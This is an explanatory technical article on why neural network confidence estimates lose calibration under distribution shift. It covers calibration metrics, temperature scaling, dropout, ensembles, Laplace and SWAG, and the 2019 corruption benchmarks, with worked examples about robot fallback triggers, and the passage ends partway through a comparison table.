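# How neural network uncertainty estimates lose calibration when inputs differ from the training data

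## What calibration means and how it is measured

A neural network that classifies images or controls a robot usually outputs a confidence with each prediction, a number between 0 and 1 that engineers read as the probability that the prediction is right. A robot can carry out what the network proposes if the confidence is at or above a threshold, and otherwise stop, switch to a simpler controller or call a person. This rule is called a fallback trigger. It matters most when the robot encounters something unlike the network's training data, which is often when the confidence is least reliable.

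In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to control a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that views the ground ahead with a depth camera. Part of the network, called the gate, scores from 0 to 1 whether the camera image is usable. When the score drops below 0.5, the robot ignores the camera and relies on sensing its own joints and body motion. It uses the camera again only when the score reaches 0.8, and the gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. The researchers trained the gate to give scores near 1 to clean images and near 0 to deliberately corrupted ones, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the robot keeps its footing.

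If a model's confidence matched its probability of being correct, a designer could calculate the threshold for acting on a prediction instead of searching for it. Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction incurs a loss of 4 and an unnecessary fallback incurs a loss of 1. At confidence $c$, the expected loss is $4(1-c)$ for acting and $c$ for falling back, so acting has the lower expected loss whenever $c$ exceeds 0.8. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule and notes that it works only for probabilities that match reality. With any other score, the designer has to find the threshold by trial on data, and find it again each time the losses change.

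A fallback usually has drawbacks. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a robot must always choose some action, even when a monitor has flagged its network as unreliable. A delivery drone with a failing object detector can land or carry on in a degraded state, but landing on a busy road creates a new hazard.

### Confidence and calibration

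Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, and call a network perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. For robot policies, task success can take the place of a correct label. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study large pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot commands. They count a policy as calibrated if, for example, the robot completes the task in 80% of the trials where the policy reports 80% confidence.

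Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of any single one. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where one dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain, but a long run of dry days after such forecasts might. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a tally of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the stated chance was 40 to 49%.

A network is overconfident if its accuracy is lower than its stated confidence, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, call overconfidence arguably the worse fault when people use the stated confidence to decide which predictions to trust. When low confidence triggers a fallback, underconfidence causes needless handovers, which an operator will notice and complain about, while overconfidence lets bad predictions through.

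Guo and colleagues define calibration using a probability over a population of inputs, so a network with fixed weights can be calibrated on one population and badly overconfident on another. A claim that a network is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data.

### When the inputs change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the correct answer for a given input does not, so $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Pedestrians are harder to see at night, but the correct label for them is the same.

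*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates two ways an input can differ from the training data, using a driving model that learned from sunny scenes. A snowy scene is a covariate shift, because it looks different but the cars in it still belong to a class the model knows. A deer belongs to an unknown class if the training data had no deer, so none of the answers the model can give is correct. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), says a model should not make a prediction on such an input. Researchers call both kinds of input "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and Sinha and colleagues note that there is no generally agreed, precise definition of the term.

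Calibration cannot be measured on inputs from classes a classifier was not trained on, because none of its possible answers is correct and so there is no hit rate to compare with its confidence. Shown a deer, an ordinary classifier trained on ten other classes still names one of them, with a confidence of at least 0.1 because its probabilities must sum to 1. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore measured accuracy and calibration on distorted images of known classes. For images of unknown classes, they reported only the network's confidence and how widely it spread its probabilities over the classes (entropy). With robot policies, researchers can partly get around the lack of a correct label by comparing confidence with task success, since they can count how often a gripper lifts an unfamiliar object.

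### Uncertainty from noise and from ignorance

Low confidence can come from noise or ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili gives 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while nothing removes the uncertainty about the toss. They note that the origin may not matter if a system has to answer regardless. It does matter if the system can refuse, wait or look again. For example, moving the camera might help a robot that has a blurred view of a familiar cup, but it may not help if the robot has a sharp view of an object it has never encountered.

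*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on which data is added. The usual description, that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, omits this condition. In the proof's central example, all training inputs come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, a hidden switch determines the label. Samples from the first region carry no information about the switch, so the prediction in the second region stays at 50–50 however many are collected. A single labelled sample from the second region reveals the switch's setting. Similarly, a company that logs only daytime flights might not reduce its uncertainty about night flights by logging more daytime ones.

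Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that papers compute epistemic uncertainty from different quantities, including densities, information gain and variances. They list as misleading the claim that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. The definitions alone do not guarantee that a network's estimate will rise where it should, so each method has to be tested experimentally.

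### The formulas

Take $n$ predictions with confidences $c_i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. To estimate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

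ECE measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy within each group of predictions, so the result depends somewhat on how one groups them. Ovadia and colleagues point out a more basic weakness, which is that a useless forecast can score perfectly. A network that is right 88% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.88 to every input has an ECE of zero, but a trigger set to fire when confidence drops below 0.80 would never fire.

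The signed calibration error of Seligmann and colleagues drops the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

This sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, however the predictions are grouped. Negative values mean overconfidence. A network gets the best score, zero, whenever its average confidence equals its accuracy, even if it is overconfident on half its inputs and equally underconfident on the rest. Seligmann and colleagues found that such cancellation was uncommon in their experiments. The signed and unsigned errors were usually almost the same size, because most models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

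The Brier score is a squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. A version for classifiers sums the squared error over the probabilities of all classes. Some researchers, including Ovadia and colleagues, then divide this sum by the number of classes and others do not, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

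Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, shows why this second ingredient is needed. The average Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The last term is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, and discrimination is the improvement that comes from telling cases apart. Resin re-examined a recalibration method that earlier work had praised for its low calibration error. Across seven image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method cut the miscalibration term by more than 90%. It also lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%, a loss that calibration error alone does not reveal.

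Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the other common proper score:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log c_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

Negative log-likelihood is lower when a forecast gave higher probability to what actually happened, and its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. A wrong prediction scores 3.0 at confidence 0.95 and 6.9 at 0.999, whereas the squared error in the formula above never exceeds 1. The heavy penalty suits safety work, but Ovadia and colleagues warn that the score can put too much weight on extreme probabilities. A handful of confident errors can also dominate an average.

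Many robot networks predict a quantity, such as a distance, and no class at all. Here a model can give an interval from $L(x)$ to $U(x)$ that should contain the true value $t$ with a chosen probability. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, set that probability at 90% and measure coverage, the share of true values that fall inside:

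$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{L(x_i)\le t_i\le U(x_i)\}.$$

Prediction intervals score well on coverage if they contain the true value at the stated rate, however wide they are. For a target of 90%, coverage of 70% indicates overconfidence and coverage of 99% indicates underconfidence. Coverage is an average, like ECE, so intervals with 90% coverage overall can still miss nearly every time for some group of inputs.

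### A worked example

Suppose a robot has a trigger that hands over control whenever its network's confidence is below 0.80. On 100 familiar inputs, the network gives confidence 0.95 on 80 and is right on 76 of them, and gives 0.60 on the other 20 and is right on 12. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups. Then the lighting changes. On 100 new inputs, the network gives 0.95 on 70 but is right on only 49 of them, and gives 0.60 on the other 30 and is right on 12.

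| | Familiar inputs | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 61% |
| Average confidence | 0.88 | 0.845 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.235 |
| Signed calibration error | 0 | −0.235 |
| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.275 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.293 | 0.880 |
| Fallbacks | 20 | 30 |
| Failures among executed actions | 4 of 80 (5%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |

After the shift, the trigger seems from the outside to be working, since it fires 50% more often than before, but the failure rate among the actions it lets through has risen sixfold. With the penalties assumed earlier, 4 for a wrong action and 1 for an unnecessary fallback, the total for 100 inputs rises from 28 to 96. Handing over every time would have given a total of 61, so the robot would now do better without the network, although the trigger gives no sign of this.

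A calibrated network with the same accuracy in each group would have had confidences of 0.70 and 0.40. Both are below 0.80, so the trigger would have handed over all 100 inputs, which is the right decision at these costs.

Resin's decomposition separates the effect of miscalibration from the effect of a harder task. Of the 0.189 rise in the Brier score, 0.132 comes from the uncertainty term, which grew because the task became harder. Discrimination barely changed, from 0.020 to 0.019, so the network still ranks its predictions almost as well as before. The miscalibration term rose from zero to 0.056. Researchers, including Ovadia and colleagues, expect accuracy to drop on shifted inputs. They hope uncertainty will rise correspondingly, so that a person or downstream program can take the drop into account. In the example, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points but average confidence fell by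 only 3.5. Tests of uncertainty under shift are designed to measure this failure of confidence to fall with accuracy.

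## 2015 to 2017: dropout, ensembles and temperature scaling

Most of the methods that researchers later tested under distribution shift date from 2015 to 2017. Some use the output of a single trained network, either as it is or after correcting it. The others average the predictions of many networks, or of many versions of one network, and treat disagreement among the predictions as a sign of uncertainty.

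### The softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to 1, and the network's confidence is the largest of them:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

An ordinary classifier already computes this confidence, so using it takes no extra computation. It depends heavily on the size of the logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94, and doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises it to 0.997. Training fits the logits on the training inputs and does little to control them elsewhere. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketch a two-class problem in which the network assigns probability 1 to a class at a point far from all its training data, only because the fitted function happens to have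 a large value there.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the softmax probability was still useful. It tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones or for unfamiliar inputs, so a threshold can catch some of both. This result concerns how the scores rank and doesn't establish that they are calibrated. For example, a network that gave 0.99 to familiar images and 0.95 to unfamiliar ones would rank them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.80 would accept both. They also note that the softmax function rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes when the input is unfamiliar, although a network with no basis for an answer would ideally do so.

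*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) improved on the plain softmax score by widening the gap in scores between familiar and unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the method cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted by mistake from 34.7% to 4.3%. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes the plain softmax score as a general-purpose baseline "that is nontrivial to surpass".

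### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated, even on test data similar to their training data. On CIFAR-100, a 5-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.53%, and its confidence was well above its accuracy.

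"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) found that calibration got worse with greater depth or width, with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers to ease training), and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The paper offers a plausible mechanism but does not claim to have proved a cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss (the negative log-likelihood) further only by raising its confidence in them. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the same images got worse.

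Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

An engineer trains the network as usual, freezes its weights, and then searches for the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With $T=2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.94. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy does not change. The search takes a fraction of a second, and dividing the logits by $T$ adds almost no computation at run time.

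Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. More flexible corrections mostly did no better, and one that fits a matrix of parameters overfitted the held-out data, raising the error to 25.49%.

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution, so their results don't establish how well temperature scaling works on unfamiliar inputs. The method also applies the same $T$ to every input, so it can do little to adjust for unfamiliar ones. With two classes, dividing the logits by $T$ never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so it has the same effect on a fallback trigger as moving the confidence threshold.

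### Many networks that fit the same data

Temperature scaling corrects the one function that training happened to find. Many other functions fit the same training data about equally well, and they can differ a great deal where there are no data. Bayesian inference offers a way to use them all. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before training, and updates it to a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, the distribution over weights $w$ after seeing the training data $D$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over all possible weights:

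$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposes a non-Bayesian method that relies on a similar average, over "multiple models consistent with the training data". The hope behind all these methods is that models that have to agree near the training data will disagree away from it, where the data don't constrain their predictions. This disagreement would widen the prediction intervals and flatten the averaged probabilities when a robot needs a warning.

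Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even an exact calculation of the Bayesian average does not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates under shift, because the model's assumptions may be wrong for the new data. Nobody can do the exact calculation for a network of practical size, so the methods average a manageable set of networks. They differ mainly in how they choose that set.

### Variational inference over weights

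Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, replace each weight with a Gaussian distribution that has its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Together these Gaussians form a distribution $q(w)$ that stands in for the true posterior. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise

$$\mathcal{F} = \text{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr].$$

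The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p(w)$. The second term falls as networks drawn from $q$ fit the training data better. After training, $\sigma$ is small for weights that the data determine closely and can stay large for weights that hardly affect the fit.

Each training step draws random noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, sets every weight to $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, computes the loss for that network, and updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by gradient descent. To make a prediction, the user draws several sets of weights from $q$, runs the network on the input with each set, and averages the outputs.

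The method doubles the number of parameters, and a training step takes about twice as long as one with dropout. Running time grows with the number of networks drawn. Gal and Ghahramani said such models required a prohibitive amount of computation, but the introductory textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still covers the method.

Blundell and colleagues support their claim about unfamiliar inputs with a plot. They fitted noisy points from a wavy curve with one input variable and looked at the regions without any points. There, an ordinary network's predicted variance fell to zero and it produced a single extrapolation, while the intervals from Bayes by Backprop widened. One curve is weak evidence for how the method behaves on camera images with thousands of pixels. Blundell and colleagues also mention that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty. They worried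 that this would make a learning agent explore too little, but did not see that in their tests.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. In normal use, all units stay on. Gal and Ghahramani proposed to keep switching units off at random in use as well. Their procedure passes the same input through the network $T$ times, with different units missing each time, and averages the outputs $\hat{y}_1,\dots,\hat{y}_T$. (This $T$ is a number of passes and has nothing to do with temperature.) For a network that predicts one quantity, the mean and variance are

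$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t(x), \qquad \text{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t(x)^2 - \mu(x)^2.$$

The term $1/\tau$ represents noise in the data. Gal and Ghahramani calculate $\tau$ from the dropout rate, the weight decay, the number of training examples and an assumption about how smooth the true function is. None of these depends on $x$, so the noise term is the same for every input, and only the spread of the passes can change when an input is unfamiliar. A classifier instead averages its softmax probabilities over the passes.

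Gal and Ghahramani justified Monte Carlo dropout by arguing that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation. They argued that a good approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas designers often choose the dropout rate without using that data. They found it more plausible to see the repeated passes with dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

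A network already trained with dropout needs no further training to produce uncertainty estimates. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes for their plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. They add that running the passes in parallel keeps the running time constant, but this holds only if the hardware has spare capacity, because each pass adds computation.

To test extrapolation, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and asked for predictions far beyond the end of the record. Ordinary dropout, with all units on, predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also gave a wrong prediction, but in networks built from ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, the spread of predictions increased. In networks built from tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread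 stayed bounded, and was small enough that they plotted eight standard deviations instead of the two used in the other plots. Both kinds of network were trained on the same data, so the spread far from that data depended on the designer's choice of unit.

Gal and Ghahramani's other test used a handwritten 1, which they rotated in steps to produce 12 images. They passed each image 100 times through a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the outputs varied enormously between passes, and Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a system should ask a person in such cases. The experiment shows that the spread of outputs can change when the input changes, but one digit is too little to show how often this happens.

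### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, but results got worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. To smooth the predictions, they optionally add training examples that have been slightly altered to raise the loss.

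For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities. For regression, each member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and learns both by minimising

$$\frac{\log \sigma_m^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)}.$$

The second term punishes a member that is wrong and claims a small variance, and the first stops it from claiming a large variance everywhere. The ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means, and its variance has two parts:

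$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{mean of the members' variances}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{variance of the members' means}}.$$

Engineers usually read the first part as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. Before this work, a common shortcut was to train networks that predict only a mean and use the second part alone. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the shortcut on a dataset of songs and their release years, and found that intervals meant to contain 80% of the true values contained 20%.

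An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the training, storage and computation of one, though separate machines can train the members in parallel. Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

In "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" (2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. They measured entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. As they added members, the ensemble's entropy on the letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes, and dropout remained almost certain about some letters. The pattern was similar for networks trained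 on photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. With networks trained only on ImageNet's dogs, uncertainty estimates for other classes also improved as the ensemble grew. The results appear as histograms without a summary number, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

They also tested both methods as triggers for a fallback, accepting only predictions above a confidence threshold. On a mixture of digits and letters, Monte Carlo dropout's high-confidence predictions were often wrong, and the ensemble did considerably better. But the ensemble's networks, which were trained from different starting points, agreed most on the letter I, an unknown class that looks like the digit 1.

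### A stopping distance on ice

Suppose that a mobile robot uses an ensemble of five networks to predict how far it will travel after it brakes. All the training data come from dry floors. The members predict 10.0, 10.2, 9.8, 10.1 and 9.9 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The ensemble's mean is 10.0 m, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = 0.5^2 + \frac{0^2+0.2^2+0.2^2+0.1^2+0.1^2}{5} = 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27.$$

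The standard deviation is therefore 0.52 m. A 90% Gaussian interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, so it runs from about 9.1 to 10.9 m. Disagreement among the members contributes only 7% of the variance, and the old shortcut of using disagreement alone would have given an interval from 9.8 to 10.2 m. If the members' predicted standard deviation of 0.5 m is right for dry floors, this narrower interval would contain the true distance only about 36% of the time.

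On an icy floor, the robot takes 13 m to stop, which is 5.8 standard deviations above the prediction. The ensemble's Gaussian assigns a probability of about 4 in a billion to a distance at least that long. For a 90% interval around 10 m to reach 13 m, the members' means would have needed a standard deviation of about 1.75 m, but theirs was 0.14 m. A trigger based on disagreement would not have fired, because the members had all learned the same thing about dry floors and none had learned anything about ice.

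### Laplace, SWAG and uncertainty in the last layer

Some researchers tried to get the benefits of a posterior from a single training run. The Laplace approximation goes back to the 18th century, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. It takes the weights $\hat{w}$ of a trained network and places a Gaussian around them:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat{w},\, H^{-1}\bigr).$$

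Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around $\hat{w}$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights tightly there, and wide in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

For a network with a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, therefore recommend a simplified matrix for the last layer alone, with all earlier layers fixed. This works on a network that someone else has trained, and development of the approach continues in packages such as *laplax* (2025). However, the last layer receives only the features that the earlier layers compute, so if those layers produce the same features for an icy floor as for a dry one, the uncertainty from the last layer's weights will be the same for both.

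SWAG, by Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, uses the path that the weights take during training. It keeps training an already good network at a constant learning rate and records the weights at regular intervals. It then fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\Bigl(\bar{w},\, \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

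The mean $\bar{w}$ is the average of the recorded weights. The diagonal matrix holds the variance of each weight, and the low-rank matrix describes how the weights varied together over the last few recordings. Maddox and colleagues made predictions by drawing 30 networks from this Gaussian and averaging their outputs.

Daxberger and colleagues timed these methods against a single ordinary network. Deep ensembles and variational inference took two to five times as long, both to train and to run. SWAG took almost twice as long to train and more than ten times as long to run. The last-layer Laplace approximation added almost no time.

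Daxberger and colleagues also measured average confidence on unfamiliar images for networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. An ordinary network averaged 76.1%, their standard Laplace method 69.0%, an ensemble 65.4% and variational inference 58.8%. A trigger needs confidence to be low on unfamiliar images and high on familiar ones. A common measure of this is the probability that a familiar image gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The ensemble scored highest at 94.0%, the ordinary network reached 92.1%, and variational inference came last at 88.7%, despite its low confidence on unfamiliar images. Another Laplace variant had the lowest average confidence, 55.7%, but they had picked it for its performance under shift.

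Maddox and colleagues tested calibration with images of known classes from a different source. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, which has similar classes but different photographs. Accuracy fell from about 96% to about 77%. For one type of network, the expected calibration error changed as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (familiar) | STL-10 (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.7% | 15.6% |
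| Averaged weights | 0.9% | 14.1% |
| Averaged weights with temperature scaling | 0.8% | 13.7% |
| Averaged weights with dropout | 0.9% | 14.2% |
| SWAG | 0.9% | 10.2% |

On images like those in the training data, the last four methods performed almost identically. On STL-10, temperature scaling and dropout made almost no difference to the network with averaged weights. SWAG did best there, but its calibration error was still more than eleven times its error on CIFAR-10.

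## 2019: the first large test under shift

The inventors of these methods ran most of the early tests on unfamiliar inputs, and each group chose its own data and networks. It was therefore unclear whether an ensemble that did well on images of letters would also beat SWAG on photographs from a new source. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind tested seven methods on the same data with the same kinds of network, and made the inputs less like the training data in steps.

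### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The steps came from a benchmark published earlier the same year. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used software to damage ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways, each at five strengths. Three types add noise, and four blur the image as a badly focused or moving camera would. Four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight. The remaining four change the contrast, stretch small regions, enlarge the pixels or compress the file. The resulting dataset is called ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C applies the same damage to the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

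Blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so this is a covariate shift, and researchers can score predictions as they would on clean images. At the lowest strength, a corruption can be hard to notice, while at the highest it can make the picture almost unrecognizable. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, and supplied four extra types for use in developing methods.

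They used the benchmark to measure accuracy. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured each network's errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, a network from 2012. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, a more modern 50-layer network scored 77%, but it also made far fewer errors on clean photographs (24% against 44%). When they counted only the errors that corruption added, it scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, so networks had become better at recognising objects but no better at coping with corruption.

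### The design of the study

Ovadia and colleagues asked whether confidence falls along with accuracy. They used 16 of the 19 corruption types at all five strengths, which gave 80 damaged versions of each set of test images, and added other kinds of data:

| Training data | Network | Shifted inputs | Inputs from no trained class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small convolutional network | Digits rotated or moved sideways | Letters |
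| CIFAR-10 | 20 layers | 80 corrupted versions | House numbers |
| ImageNet | 50 layers | 80 corrupted versions | None |
| Posts from 10 internet newsgroups | Recurrent network for text | Posts from 10 other newsgroups | Sentences from an unrelated collection |
| 37 million online advertisements, clicked or not | Three hidden layers | Advertisements with some features replaced at random | None |

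The seven methods were a plain network using its softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference over the weights, an ensemble of ten networks, and two versions that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. For the image and click data, the methods that use random sampling averaged the outputs of at least 128 passes for each prediction.

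The researchers tuned each method's settings on held-out data without any shift, except on ImageNet, where they did no tuning. This means that no method was tuned for the corruptions. An engineer who chooses a threshold before a robot leaves the laboratory is in the same position. Ovadia and colleagues mention blurred camera lenses and degrading sensors as everyday causes of shift, and few engineers could predict how blurred a lens will get.

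In the newsgroup test, unlike the others, the "shifted" posts come from groups that the network had no label for, so the study compares entropy on those posts instead of calibration error. It also measures accuracy on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar posts, counting only predictions above a given confidence.

### How much calibration worsened

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, worked out the errors at each strength from predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had released. For the plain network on CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, averaged over the 16 corruption types, rose like this:

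| Strength of corruption | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 4.6% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 23.6% | 31.5% |

The mildest corruption doubled the error. At strength 5, a network with an average confidence of 80% would be right less than half the time if nearly all of the gap between confidence and accuracy is overconfidence.

The next table compares the methods' calibration errors, in per cent. The columns for all strengths come from Ovadia and colleagues and give the lower quartile, median and upper quartile over the corrupted versions. The columns for strength 5 come from Krishnan and Tickoo and give the median over the 16 types of corruption.

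| Method | CIFAR-10, all strengths | CIFAR-10, strength 5 | ImageNet, all strengths | ImageNet, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7, 12.7, 28.8 | 30.2 | 5.7, 10.2, 16.4 | 17.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2, 4.9, 18.0 | 18.3 | 3.1, 7.2, 12.9 | 13.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1, 3.7, 11.0 | 10.5 | 2.2, 3.2, 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1, 3.4, 17.4 | 18.9 | 1.7, 4.3, 10.9 | 13.4 |
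| Variational inference | 2.9, 6.4, 18.7 | 21.5 | – | 11.4 |
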